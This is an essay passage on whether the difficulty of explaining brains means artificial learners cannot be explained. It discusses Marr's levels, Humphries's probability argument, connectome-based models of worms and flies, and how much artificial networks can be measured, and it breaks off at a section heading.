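# Limits on the scientific explanation of brains and artificial learners

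## The argument from brains to artificial learners

Neuroscience has no complete account of how brains produce cognition, which includes abilities such as perceiving, remembering, speaking and deciding. The people who build artificial intelligence report a similar gap, since nobody can say in detail how their systems write, translate and program. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every leading laboratory now has a team trying to work out what its own models are doing. Some writers argue that if science cannot explain the brain, it should not expect to explain a machine that learns. Whether that follows depends on why the brain remains unexplained.

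A brain consists largely of nerve cells, or neurons, and the human brain has tens of billions of them. Each neuron collects signals from others and, when the combined signal is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse along a fibre. The pulse crosses to the next neurons at junctions called synapses, where it makes them more or less likely to send pulses of their own. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and neuroscientists regard this as a large part of the physical basis of learning.

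An artificial network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns every negative total into zero. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that the physiology of real neurons inspired this design. Programmers choose how many units there are and how they connect, but training sets the weights. The program runs on an example, a formula measures how far the output is from the desired one, and a learning rule shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After very many examples, the network performs its task using millions or billions of numbers that no person wrote. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at Redwood Research,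 told Axios that the process is less like designing a model's behaviour than like "growing it".

### Four things called understanding

People who argue over whether anyone understands a brain or a network often confuse four achievements. The example of a shop's cash register is enough to show how they differ.

A cashier who has used a register for a week can predict its behaviour, for example that goods at 2.30 and 4.50 will come to 6.80. An engineer could simulate the register by copying every transistor into software and running the copy. A mechanistic explanation describes how the parts and their interactions produce what the system does, well enough to predict the effect of changing a part. The register adds the rightmost digits first and carries one to the next column when a sum exceeds 9. Anyone who knows this can work out that a register with a broken carry will still add 23 and 45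 correctly but will give 62 for 27 and 45. One can also state the goal the system serves. The register does addition, which is why the bill does not depend on the order in which the goods are rung up.

Simulation is the achievement people most easily mistake for explanation. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (2015), Gao and Ganguli imagine a model of the brain detailed down to the ion channels in each cell. They would be reluctant to say that anyone understood how behaviour came about if the only way to predict it were to run the model. They borrow the physicist Richard Feynman's benchmark that people understand a theory when they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Arjun Bharioke, one of twelve neuroscientists who answered the question in Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?*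 (2025), likewise thought that a replica would not satisfy him, because he wants to reason out what a group of neurons will do before he looks.

Prediction is insufficient for a different reason. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, describes a network that he and his colleagues trained to find the first lumbar vertebra in body scans. A radiologist counts down to the last vertebra with ribs and takes the next one. The network often failed on unfamiliar scans, and Elton suspects it used some shortcut, such as picking the bright object just above the kidneys. On ordinary scans the two methods give the same answer, so we cannot tell from correct answers which one the network uses.

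David Marr, a vision scientist, gave the standard vocabulary for these distinctions in his 1982 book *Vision*. He separated three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of course notes, applies them to the cash register. At the computational level stands the theory of addition, that is, what the machine computes and the rules that any correct answer must obey. The algorithmic level holds the procedure, adding the smallest digits first and carrying. At the implementation level there are wires and transistors. Older registers ran a similar procedure on cogs, so the levels can vary somewhat independently. (Marr had earlier counted four levels, "nearly independent" of one another, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*.)

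Goals belong to Marr's top level, and a mechanistic explanation usually joins the lower two. In Lindsay's reading, most neuroscientists want roughly the middle level, a compressed set of steps by which neurons turn inputs into actions. Critics of the scheme include Ehud Ahissar, who objected in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre collection that brains evolved in animals that were trying to survive and that nobody ever gave them a task, so the search for the problem a brain region "solves" may mislead. An artificial network does have a stated training objective, which gives its investigators a small advantage at the top level, but an objective such as "predict the next word" doesn't explain how a model does arithmetic.

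### The argument in premises

With "explain" taken in the mechanistic sense, the argument runs:

1. Science cannot explain how brains produce cognition.
2. The cause of this failure is some feature that artificial learners share.
3. Therefore a full explanation of artificial learners is unrealistic.

According to Elton, parts of the brain appear to work by interpolating between a huge number of stored cases, with billions of parameters and no short list of rules behind them. If evolution settled on a design with uninterpretable components, he expects advanced AI to have them as well. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the stronger claim that some decisions of a superintelligent system could never be explained, even in principle. He supports this partly by comparing such systems with people, who are also "black boxes" and are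 notoriously bad at saying how they recognise a face. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott extend the comparison to complex systems in general. Drivers often cannot say why they chose one parking space over another, and since the largest models are now similarly complex, Hendrycks and Hiscott find it ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a model's reasoning. They recommend studying such systems from the top down, as meteorologists study weather.

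All of these versions depend on the second premise. Even if the first is true, it implies nothing about machines by itself, because brains might be unexplained for reasons that do not apply to machines. The most obvious such reason is that neuroscientists can record from only a tiny fraction of the cells in a brain and can alter even fewer. In an artificial network, as Lindsay stresses, researchers can read every unit and connection at once, under any condition, and change whichever they like. This is not possible even in *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. If brains remain unexplained because neuroscientists lack measurements, premise 2 is false.

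Sarkar (2022) runs into this difficulty in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, which reasons from human minds to "brain-scale" models. People cannot fully explain themselves, he writes, because they cannot sample their own neurons, their memories are imperfect, and much of what influences them is unconscious or unnoticed. Most of these are failures of access, and Sarkar concedes that engineers could in theory replay any decision of a model and inspect it in as much detail as they want. He answers that the raw numbers are not an explanation until somebody summarises them and puts them in context. He may well be right, but this argument is about networks and does not depend on any comparison with brains.

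A better case for the second premise starts from what brains and artificial networks have in common. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes a challenge for both fields, which is to find out how large numbers of interconnected elements transform a stimulus, stage by stage, until the system recognises an object. But a shared task doesn't establish a shared obstacle. The possible obstacles include weak methods of analysis, different mechanisms behind the same behaviour, noise, emergent properties, mathematical barriers, the length of an adequate explanation, and conscious experience. Artificial networks may have some of these in full and others not at all. Elton's appeal to evolution also has a gap, since engineers can aim to make networks easy to explain, whereas natural selection never favoured brains for that quality. He replies that simple models tend to fail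 on messy data, which is again a claim about data and models.

Others argue in the opposite direction, from artificial networks to brains. Lingyu Li, in *Impossibility of neuroscience and illusion of resolution*, observes that researchers have perfect resolution on artificial networks and still cannot say how billions of weights produce cognition, and asks why a sharper scanner should do better on a living brain. Gao and Ganguli made the same point in 2015 about networks whose wiring, activity and entire training history were known. Lindsay asks what makes the brain any different if artificial networks are beyond understanding. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, also reason from networks to brains, but allow that nobody has proved the task impossible.

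This reverse argument is the stronger of the two because it rules out missing data as the sole cause of the difficulty, since researchers who can see everything still struggle. It leaves open whether the remaining difficulty is permanent. Using both arguments together would be circular, because brains would be the evidence that networks are inexplicable and networks the evidence that brains are. The comparison can even support optimism. The forum post *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* takes successes in decoding brain activity as a hopeful sign for the study of artificial networks.

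The first premise is also open to doubt. Yarkoni (2018), in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, thinks that neuroscientists already know quite a lot about the brain. He expects the field's collective knowledge to grow by orders of magnitude, but any one neuroscientist's understanding to grow far less. Complete results would refute the claim that science cannot explain the brain, but not the separate claim that no one person can take in the explanation. The word "explain" can also change meaning between the premise and the conclusion. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, point out that AI researchers want to know how a model's components contribute to its output, while neuroscientists want those components to correspond to brain areas or to known phenomena. A network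 could meet the first goal without meeting the second.

Some writers conclude from the lack of a full explanation of the brain that nobody needs to know the mechanism inside an AI system either. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in an interview reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works* that nobody understands a person's brain neuron by neuron, yet people can follow rules and give reasons when asked. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) makes the philosophical case that humans explained and justified their actions for millennia while knowing nothing of the brain's internal structure. The position paper *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* adds that doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without a complete account of how they work. These are fair points about reasons and trust, but they do not help someone who wants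 to know what a system will do after a change to one of its parts, or whether the reasons it gives match the process that produced its action.

### Principled limits and "full" explanations

A principled limit is a bound that follows from a theorem, a law of nature or the nature of the knower, and more work cannot remove it. For example, astronomers cannot see objects whose light has not had time to reach Earth. A temporary gap is something unexplained because people lack data, tools or ideas that they could obtain. One such gap exists because researchers can record only a limited number of neurons at once. Gao and Ganguli estimated in 2015 that this number doubled about every 7.4 years. At that pace, they expected to wait more than a century for recordings of the million to billion neurons in the mammalian circuits behind complex behaviour. No law of nature sets the pace, and a new technique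 could change it.

A long record of failure does not show which kind of obstacle is present. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher, complains in The Conversation that people who believe in permanent mysteries see only two options, that humans can solve a problem or that they never will. Chris Olah, a founder of the research field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, places his own subject in between. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he suggested that the work may be "merely very hard", and guessed that any interesting network is harder to take apart than the Linux kernel, the large program at the core of many operating systems. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more hopeful but unproved conjecture, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which holds that humans can understand everything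 important to the behaviour of some broad class of intelligent systems. The rival possibility, also unproved, is that machines use "alien concepts" that no human could grasp.

The argument's conclusion also uses the word "full", and whether it is true depends on what that word means. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist, told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre that the chance of a complete understanding of the brain, with nothing left underspecified, is "essentially zero". He said something similar about particle physics, where the theory predicts very well but research continues. By that standard no science fully explains anything, so the conclusion is true of artificial learners but not very informative about them.

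Whether a brain or an artificial learner can be understood becomes a well-defined question once someone specifies the behaviour to be explained, the accuracy required, and the audience and its purpose. Gao and Ganguli specify the behaviour by replacing "how the brain works" with how the connections and activity of neurons give rise to a specific behaviour or computation. On accuracy, Dayan would settle for a coarse model that guides mostly effective treatment, but knows that a colleague might not. Emily Murphy, a legal scholar in the same collection, notes that our understanding of the brain stem is good enough for a legal definition of death but doesn't help with consciousness. Sarkar gives the example of a child who says he ate his brother's dessert "because he stole a sausage from me first". This answer satisfies a mother who wants a justification but would be useless to a physiologist.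 For a network, Lindsay's minimum is some description of how it works that is shorter than a list of all its weights and activity. She doesn't guarantee that a satisfying description exists, but thinks it reasonable to expect at least a shorter one, for brains as well.

### Humphries's three conditions

Mark Humphries, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Nottingham, states the pessimistic view unusually explicitly in *The limits of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter. He asks whether neuroscience could end because it had succeeded, and gives three conditions for that. The knowledge to be had about the brain must be finite, people must be able to get physical access to it, and they must be able to understand it.

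He gives grounds to doubt each. Against finitude he cites the physicist David Deutsch, for whom every good explanation raises a new question about why its details are as they are, so that problems never run out. On access, Humphries supposes that a causal account of behaviour required recording a large share of the brain's neurons while stimulating another large share, and that light was the only means of doing so. The photons would scatter in the tissue and heat it, which would change the activity under study. As for understanding, he turns to philosophers, among them Colin McGinn, who holds that human minds lack the concepts needed to grasp consciousness. Then he multiplies:

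P(finite) × P(accessible) × P(understandable) = 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.49

Each condition can be likely, and the three together still come out less likely than not.

Humphries's example, 0.79, is the largest two-decimal figure that gives this result. At 0.80 the product is 0.51, and at 0.90 it is 0.73. The calculation shows how doubts compound, but it provides no evidence about how large the doubts should be.

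Multiplying the three figures also assumes that the conditions are independent, or that the second and third figures are probabilities given that the earlier conditions hold. Neither assumption is obviously true. A finite stock of knowledge would presumably be easier to reach in full and to master than an endless one. If each condition separately has a probability of 0.79, the probability that all three hold could be anywhere from 0.37, if the failures never overlap, to 0.79, if they always coincide.

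The calculation gives a different result for an artificial network. Anyone who holds the model has complete access to its weights and activity, so the second factor is close to 1, and Humphries's other figures then give about 0.62. That number is no more meaningful than the 0.49, but the change shows that one of his three reasons for doubt does not apply to machines.

A more serious problem is that answering a stated question does not require all three conditions. Humphries illustrates a good explanation with the seasons, which follow from the tilt of the Earth's axis. Further questions about the tilt do not undo that answer. Deutsch himself draws no pessimistic conclusion from endless problems. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* reports that, when asked about consciousness, he replied that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", a confidence that the astronomer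 Martin Rees disputes. Similarly, explaining one reflex requires access only to the neurons involved in it, so the scattering of photons across a whole brain does not matter. The three conditions together bear on whether neuroscience could ever be finished, which is a much stronger demand than explaining a given behaviour to a given accuracy.

Humphries ends by suggesting, as a fallback, that neuroscience may only need to predict behaviour from brain activity, and the effects of interventions (deliberate changes to one part of a system), well enough to repair a brain that goes wrong. He is encouraged by the past decade of AI, in which prediction advanced far ahead of understanding. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, the philosophers Crook and Kästner deny that neuroscience must give up one to get the other. Humphries's fallback suggests that they have a point, because a method that reliably predicted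 the effect of altering any part of a brain would already provide much of what a mechanistic explanation must.

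## What a complete wiring diagram leaves unmeasured

Neuroscientists cannot yet say, in general, how altering one neuron will change an animal's behaviour, even in the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Both of these small animals have a published connectome, a map of every neuron in the nervous system and the connections between them. They are therefore the best available test of how much of the difficulty in explaining brains comes from missing measurements, and of which measurements are missing.

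*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes how researchers made the first complete map of a fly's brain. They stained the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photographed the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traced each neuron from slice to slice, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes before the first version was ready. The result is essentially a large table, mostly zeros, in which the entry A<sub>ij</sub> gives the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i.

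A count of synapses leaves out much of what determines whether one neuron will activate another. Mineault's list of what is missing includes the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal takes effect, and the electrical properties of the neurons. Sometimes it is unclear even whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, point out that many mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory chemicals, so their effect on neighbouring neurons has to be measured. Learning and circulating chemicals also strengthen some connections or select among them, so one diagram can contain several possible circuits. According to the entry *Drosophila connectome* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the available fly maps show only chemical synapses. They leave out gap junctions, the direct electrical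 contacts between neurons, which the worm's map includes.

Most of these omissions come from the method. An electron microscope can resolve a synapse, but only in dead tissue, so it cannot show how neurons respond to stimuli. To study living neurons, physiologists long relied on patch clamping, which requires placing a fine electrode on each cell. In practice, this works for at most about three neurons at once, according to a 2025 history of worm simulation in the magazine Asterisk, written by someone who works on the problem.

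### Forty years with the worm's connectome

In 1986, John White and his colleagues published a nearly complete map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, pieced together from five animals. The adult hermaphrodite, the usual form, has 302 neurons. If a wiring diagram were enough to reproduce a nervous system in software, this worm's nervous system should have been the first to be reproduced.

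Asterisk recounts the attempts to simulate the worm. Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös modelled its crawling in 1991, and in the late 1990s two teams, one in Oregon and one in Japan, announced more ambitious simulations that never got started. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head. The group knew how the neurons were wired but not their electrical properties, so it used machine learning to search for values that made the virtual worm react like a real one. OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began around 2011, set out to build a complete and realistic model. David Dalrymple, working on a parallel project at MIT, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned his project in 2012, and as of 2025 nobody had a simulation that behaved like the whole animal.

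The Hiroshima worm shows why guessing the missing values is unsatisfactory. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) call it essentially impossible to work out the interactions between neurons from behaviour, because many different neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour. A virtual worm may therefore recoil correctly even if its neuronal properties are wrong, and it will then probably behave incorrectly when somebody removes a neuron or tries a new stimulus. Haspel and colleagues admire OpenWorm but think data was "the limiting factor all along", because the project lacked experiments designed to supply what a simulation needs.

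### Stimulating one neuron and watching the rest

Randi and colleagues collected some of that data. They bred worms in which each neuron carried one protein that activates the cell under purple light and another that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron is active. Coloured markers let them identify each neuron by name. They held each worm still under a microscope, aimed a brief pulse of light at a single neuron, and filmed the activity of the others, moving to a new target every 30 seconds. They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each.

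The experiment covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the head. A pair counted as functionally connected if stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, by whatever route the signal travelled. This test was deliberately strict, and 1,310 pairs, about 6 per cent, passed it. A separate test identified pairs that reliably showed no response, and many pairs passed neither test.

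The team then asked whether the connectome would have predicted these results. A signal can reach a neuron through many intermediaries, so comparing responses with direct synapse counts would not have been a fair test. Instead, they simulated the whole network, taking connection strengths from the connectome, signs from the genes each neuron expresses, and delays from common assumptions. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses did respond more strongly on average. But when the team compared predicted and measured response sizes across all pairs, R² was below zero, which means that guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate.

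The poor fit might have come from wrong connection strengths and signs. To check, the researchers had a computer choose the strengths and signs that best fit their measurements, using only connections in the map. The fit improved but remained poor, so even with these adjustments, a fairly simple model could not reproduce the activity of the worm's neurons.

Part of the discrepancy came from signals that travel outside the wiring. Neurons also release molecules, including small proteins called neuropeptides, that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with a matching receptor. The researchers repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release. Fewer pairs of neurons were functionally connected in the mutants, and their signals agreed somewhat better with the wiring diagram. One neuron, called RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections,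 and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would not affect three types of neuron. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but the responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. The three types carry receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. The full data set contained 53 pairs that appear to communicate only in this way, some of them in less than a second, although neuroscientists had mostly thought that neuropeptides adjust a neuron's excitability slowly.

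Wireless signalling cannot fully explain the mismatch, because the mutants still agreed poorly with the map. The engineered worms were also sluggish, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second against 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their signals may differ from normal ones. The same stimulation sometimes produced different responses, sometimes even of the opposite sign. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that wrong assumptions in the simulation could account for some of the mismatch, but they argue that the problem is visible without a simulation, because a large fraction of the directly wired pairs showed no functional connection.

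In the analysis most informative about limits, the team tried to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. The measured signals gave better predictions than synapse counts or the simulated connectome did. Measuring what the wiring diagram lacked improved prediction, as one would expect if the gap is temporary.

Later models of the worm start from the connectome and take the missing numbers from recordings or convention. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, simulated 15 neurons that help control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. They took the strengths of the gap junctions from the connectome, but estimated the sign and strength of each chemical synapse by regression on 22 recordings of living worms. The model reproduces this one behaviour well, switching between forward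 and reverse at seemingly random moments, much as a worm does. But it takes the recorded activity of 112 other neurons as input, and it leaves out some important neurons that the recordings missed.

Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, modelled 279 neurons and found that gap junctions largely determine which groups of neurons respond together. For the signs of the chemical synapses, they followed a convention in which 26 neurons inhibit and the rest excite, because the recordings needed to confirm the signs are still lacking. Their main findings held when they instead used signs predicted from gene expression. But forty years after White's map, modellers of even this well-studied nervous system still have to guess which synapses excite, either by convention or from gene expression.

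### The plan to finish the worm

Haspel and colleagues argue that researchers can now reverse-engineer the worm's nervous system. To succeed, researchers would have to find the function that turns each neuron's and muscle cell's input activity into its output, including the effects of drifting chemicals. They would then combine these functions in a computer model with a simulated body, and the model would have to reproduce the worm's behaviour under new stimuli and after interventions. The group distinguishes such a simulation from an explanation. They use prediction to test the model, which investigators could then take apart far more easily than an animal.

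A neuron's response to two inputs together may differ from the sum of its responses to each alone. Experiments such as Randi's miss this because they stimulate one neuron at a time and reveal average effects. Haspel and colleagues propose breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying the light-sensitive protein. Most worms would then have it in one, two or three neurons, in a different combination each time. A single flash of ordinary light over the whole worm would test its combination. An automated fluid system would carry paralysed worms past the microscope ten at a time.

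They estimate that the job needs about 900,000 seconds of recording, for example ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. (The paper converts this to 250 days, but it is 250 hours, a little over ten days.) One rig could handle about 50,000 worms a year, so it would need just under two years for all of them. They say the estimate is rough because nobody knows how complicated a worm's neurons are. A well-funded laboratory could still carry out a plan of this size.

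The experiment Haspel and colleagues propose would not explain everything about the worm. Its target behaviours include crawling, feeding, egg-laying and others that can be studied in recordings of a few minutes, but not learning. Pooling data from thousands of animals also assumes that the same neuron does much the same thing in each, and biologists have recently found more variation between individuals than they expected. Haspel and colleagues propose to measure this variation too. No known principle rules out success, so whether their optimism is justified will depend on the results of the experiment.

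### A fly brain made of identical neurons

In the fruit fly, a very crude model has done surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated more than 125,000 neurons and the 50 million synapses between them. Each model neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards its resting value. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and if it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. When neuron j fires, the voltage of neuron i changes by

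W × s<sub>j</sub> × A<sub>ij</sub>

where A<sub>ij</sub> is the synapse count, s<sub>j</sub> is +1 or −1 depending on whether neuron j excites or inhibits, and W is the effect of one synapse. Thus twenty synapses push twice as hard as ten, anywhere in the brain. Software predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and this gave the signs. As Mineault notes, all neurons received the same threshold, delay and other electrical properties. The team took these from earlier work on flies, which left W as the only number to adjust.

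The researchers tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring and not just on the network's size.

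A harder test used 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. The model predicted that activating 11 of them would make MN9 fire. When the researchers activated each type with light in living flies, 10 of those 11 lifted the proboscis, as did 4 of the 95 types for which the model had predicted no effect. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but answering "no effect" every time would have scored 87 per cent, because most types do nothing to the proboscis. The model's success in finding 10 of the 14 types that lifted the proboscis, with only one false alarm, is stronger evidence for it.

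The model's mistakes can be traced to what the connectome omits. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by silencing another inhibitory neuron that would otherwise suppress the feeding circuit. Model neurons fire only when something stimulates them, so the model has no ongoing inhibition for Phantom to remove. They also wondered whether Usnea, a cell type the model wrongly predicted to be unimportant, relies on neuropeptides. When they disabled a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, in Usnea neurons only, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off.

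Shiu and colleagues also do not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate, and its connections never change, so it cannot learn. They chose feeding partly because the map contained the whole circuit from taste to muscle control, whereas it cut off many of the neurons that run from the brain to the body. For a few well-defined reflexes, the model predicts which neurons will fire when others do. It correctly predicts the effects of many interventions, so it goes some way towards a mechanistic explanation of those reflexes, though it falls short of a simulated fly.

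### Using the task to fill the gaps

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network of 45,669 neurons with the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. The connection strengths and the neurons' electrical properties were unknown. Because the fly's eye repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, the team let properties differ between cell types but gave every neuron of a type the same ones, which reduced the unknowns to 734. They set these numbers by training the network to detect motion in video clips, assuming that the real circuit does roughly the same.

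The researchers used no recordings from flies to build the model, so they could use such recordings to test it. They trained 50 versions and compared the predictions with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when the light brightens and others when it dims. The models' typical prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion, which experimenters had needed years of work on living flies to discover.

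The models needed both the real wiring and training on the task. With the real wiring but random values for the unknowns, they predicted well which cells prefer brightening or dimming, but predicted poorly which direction of motion a cell prefers. Trained models that knew only which types connect to which, without the detailed wiring, also did badly. Lappalainen and colleagues conclude that neither the wiring nor the task alone can determine a circuit's mechanism. Even together they do not determine it fully, since the 50 versions reached different settings but performed the task about equally well. The method also needs a task to train on. Motion detection is a safe guess for these cells, but for much of the brain nobody knows what the task would be, which makes Ahissar's objection that brains never had an assigned task a practical problem here.

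Other work on the fly uses the wiring as a source of hypotheses. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, inferred from the connections alone that six cell types help the fly see shapes, and left the prediction for experimenters to check. Sometimes the same diagram supports opposite expectations. Studies of the fly connectome as a graph find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead models how activity would flow along those paths, and finds that it mostly stays within small, independent groups of neurons. It concludes that researchers will have to stimulate neurons in living flies to find out.

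### Virtual flies in 2026

In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body and produced several behaviours. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model is based on one that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, and Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. In a real fly, most commands to the legs and wings pass through the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, but the map behind Shiu's model does not include it. Eon must have supplied the connection some other way. Until outsiders can inspect it, they cannot tell how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's wiring. The company also said it would emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years.

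*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, maps the brain and attached nerve cord of a male fly, which together contain about 166,700 neurons. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that 12 per cent of the neurons in the male's brain show wiring differences between the sexes. According to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Gerry Rubin, a senior author, said that theorists used to ask how a brain could work in general and now have to show how this particular wiring could do it. The same report mentions a neuron found in the female fly but missing from one side of the male's brain. Measuring how much individual flies differ will probably require dozens more maps.

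Within days, people on the internet had virtual flies playing video games and steering a robot. Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked into the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not run a full loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one song, made little use of what it saw and failed on other songs. In other projects, the programmers had attached a flexible, trainable controller to the connectome or retrained the strengths of the connectome's own connections. A large enough trainable program can learn a game with almost any network inside it, so success is not evidence about flies. These demonstrations would need a control like Shiu's shuffling test. Mineault regards building a working loop through an intact connectome as an unsolved research problem.

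### How far light can reach

Both animals are small enough for researchers to record activity in much or all of the brain with a microscope. A worm's nervous system is at most about 50 microns thick, roughly the width of a hair. According to Asterisk, current optical methods reach about 750 microns into tissue, so whole-brain recordings are limited to worms, flies and very young fish.

That figure is partly due to physics. The scattering that Humphries described makes images dimmer and blurrier with depth. A brighter beam compensates for this but adds to the heating, and intense light also bleaches the glowing proteins and injures cells. Dim light gives noisy readings because photons arrive irregularly. A count averaging 100 will vary by about 10 from one reading to the next, enough to hide a 10 per cent change in a neuron's glow. Watching more neurons, or watching them more often, therefore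 takes more light in total, and living tissue can tolerate only a limited amount.

The 750-micron limit can change because it depends on the colour of the light, the design of the microscope and the brightness of the proteins, all of which engineers have improved. The history of microscopy also gives reason not to treat such figures as final. Physicists have long known that a lens cannot separate two points closer together than about 200 nanometres in visible light. That law still holds for ordinary images, but super-resolution methods now reveal details of 100 nanometres or less. Damage from the preparation is also partly an engineering problem. Randi's worms would not have developed normally with the light-sensitive protein present from birth, so the team used a drug to switch on the gene later in life. The worms were still sluggish, which a less toxic protein might fix.

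Larger brains also have far more neurons to stimulate. At Randi's pace of one neuron every 30 seconds, stimulating each of a mouse's 70 million neurons once would take about 67 years, and a mouse lives for two or three. Worm researchers can divide the work among thousands of animals because they can find the same 302 neurons in each, but a neuron in one mouse's cortex generally has no exact counterpart in another's. Haspel and colleagues concede that finding the input-output function of a human cortical neuron by stimulation seems infeasible, since it has some 10,000 inputs. They hope that studying the worm will let researchers predict a neuron's function from its structure and molecules, which can be mapped in dead tissue of any size. Rules learned from worms may not hold for people, but if they do, researchers could work out what a human neuron does without stimulating it.

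### What an artificial network leaves unmeasured

Artificial networks have almost none of these gaps because, as Lindsay stressed, researchers can read and change every unit and connection. Only operations specified in the program can affect a unit, so no chemicals act on it outside its connections. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so the network, unlike a mouse, does not learn from experiments on it.

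Randi and colleagues needed 113 worms to test two-thirds of the neuron pairs in the worm's head, which has 188 neurons. An ordinary computer could test every pair in an artificial network of that size in a moment, without tiring or damaging the network. Large commercial models have billions of weights, so researchers can't test every combination of interventions on them either, but they can still make any particular measurement. Worm researchers have wanted a faithful simulation since the 1990s, whereas anyone who copies an artificial network's program already has one, because the copy behaves as the original does.

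The poor match between the worm's wiring and its signals is therefore no reason to expect the same trouble with a machine. Nobody can yet measure the strengths of all the synapses in a fly's visual system, so Lappalainen's team had to let training choose 734 numbers for each of its 50 models. Each finished model is an artificial network, so researchers can inspect those numbers and the activity of every unit. Companies keep the weights of many leading AI models secret, so outside researchers can query them but not inspect them. A company could remove that obstacle by releasing the weights.

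## Analysis methods tested on systems whose workings are known

Even complete measurements must be analysed before they explain anything, and analyses of brains are hard to judge because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can test a method by applying it to a system they already understand and checking whether it leads to the known answer. If the method fails, its results on brains deserve less trust, but even if it succeeds, it may still fail on a more complicated system.

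Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, took the idea of testing methods on a system whose workings are known from a school mathematics teacher. He imagined his fellow biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Somebody would notice that the music stops without a certain long metal object, presumably the aerial, and name it the Most Important Component. They could eventually replace a part that had visibly burnt out, but they could not repair a radio whose adjustable parts were out of tune, because neither the look of the parts nor their connections would reveal the fault. A connectome that leaves out synaptic strengths has the same weakness. An engineer could repair the radio, and Lazebnik attributed the difference to the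 engineer's precise, quantitative way of describing circuits.

The radio example and *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* are both thought experiments. In the second, a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged by a hammer. She learns which parts the video display needs, but not how the computer works.

### A microprocessor as the experimental animal

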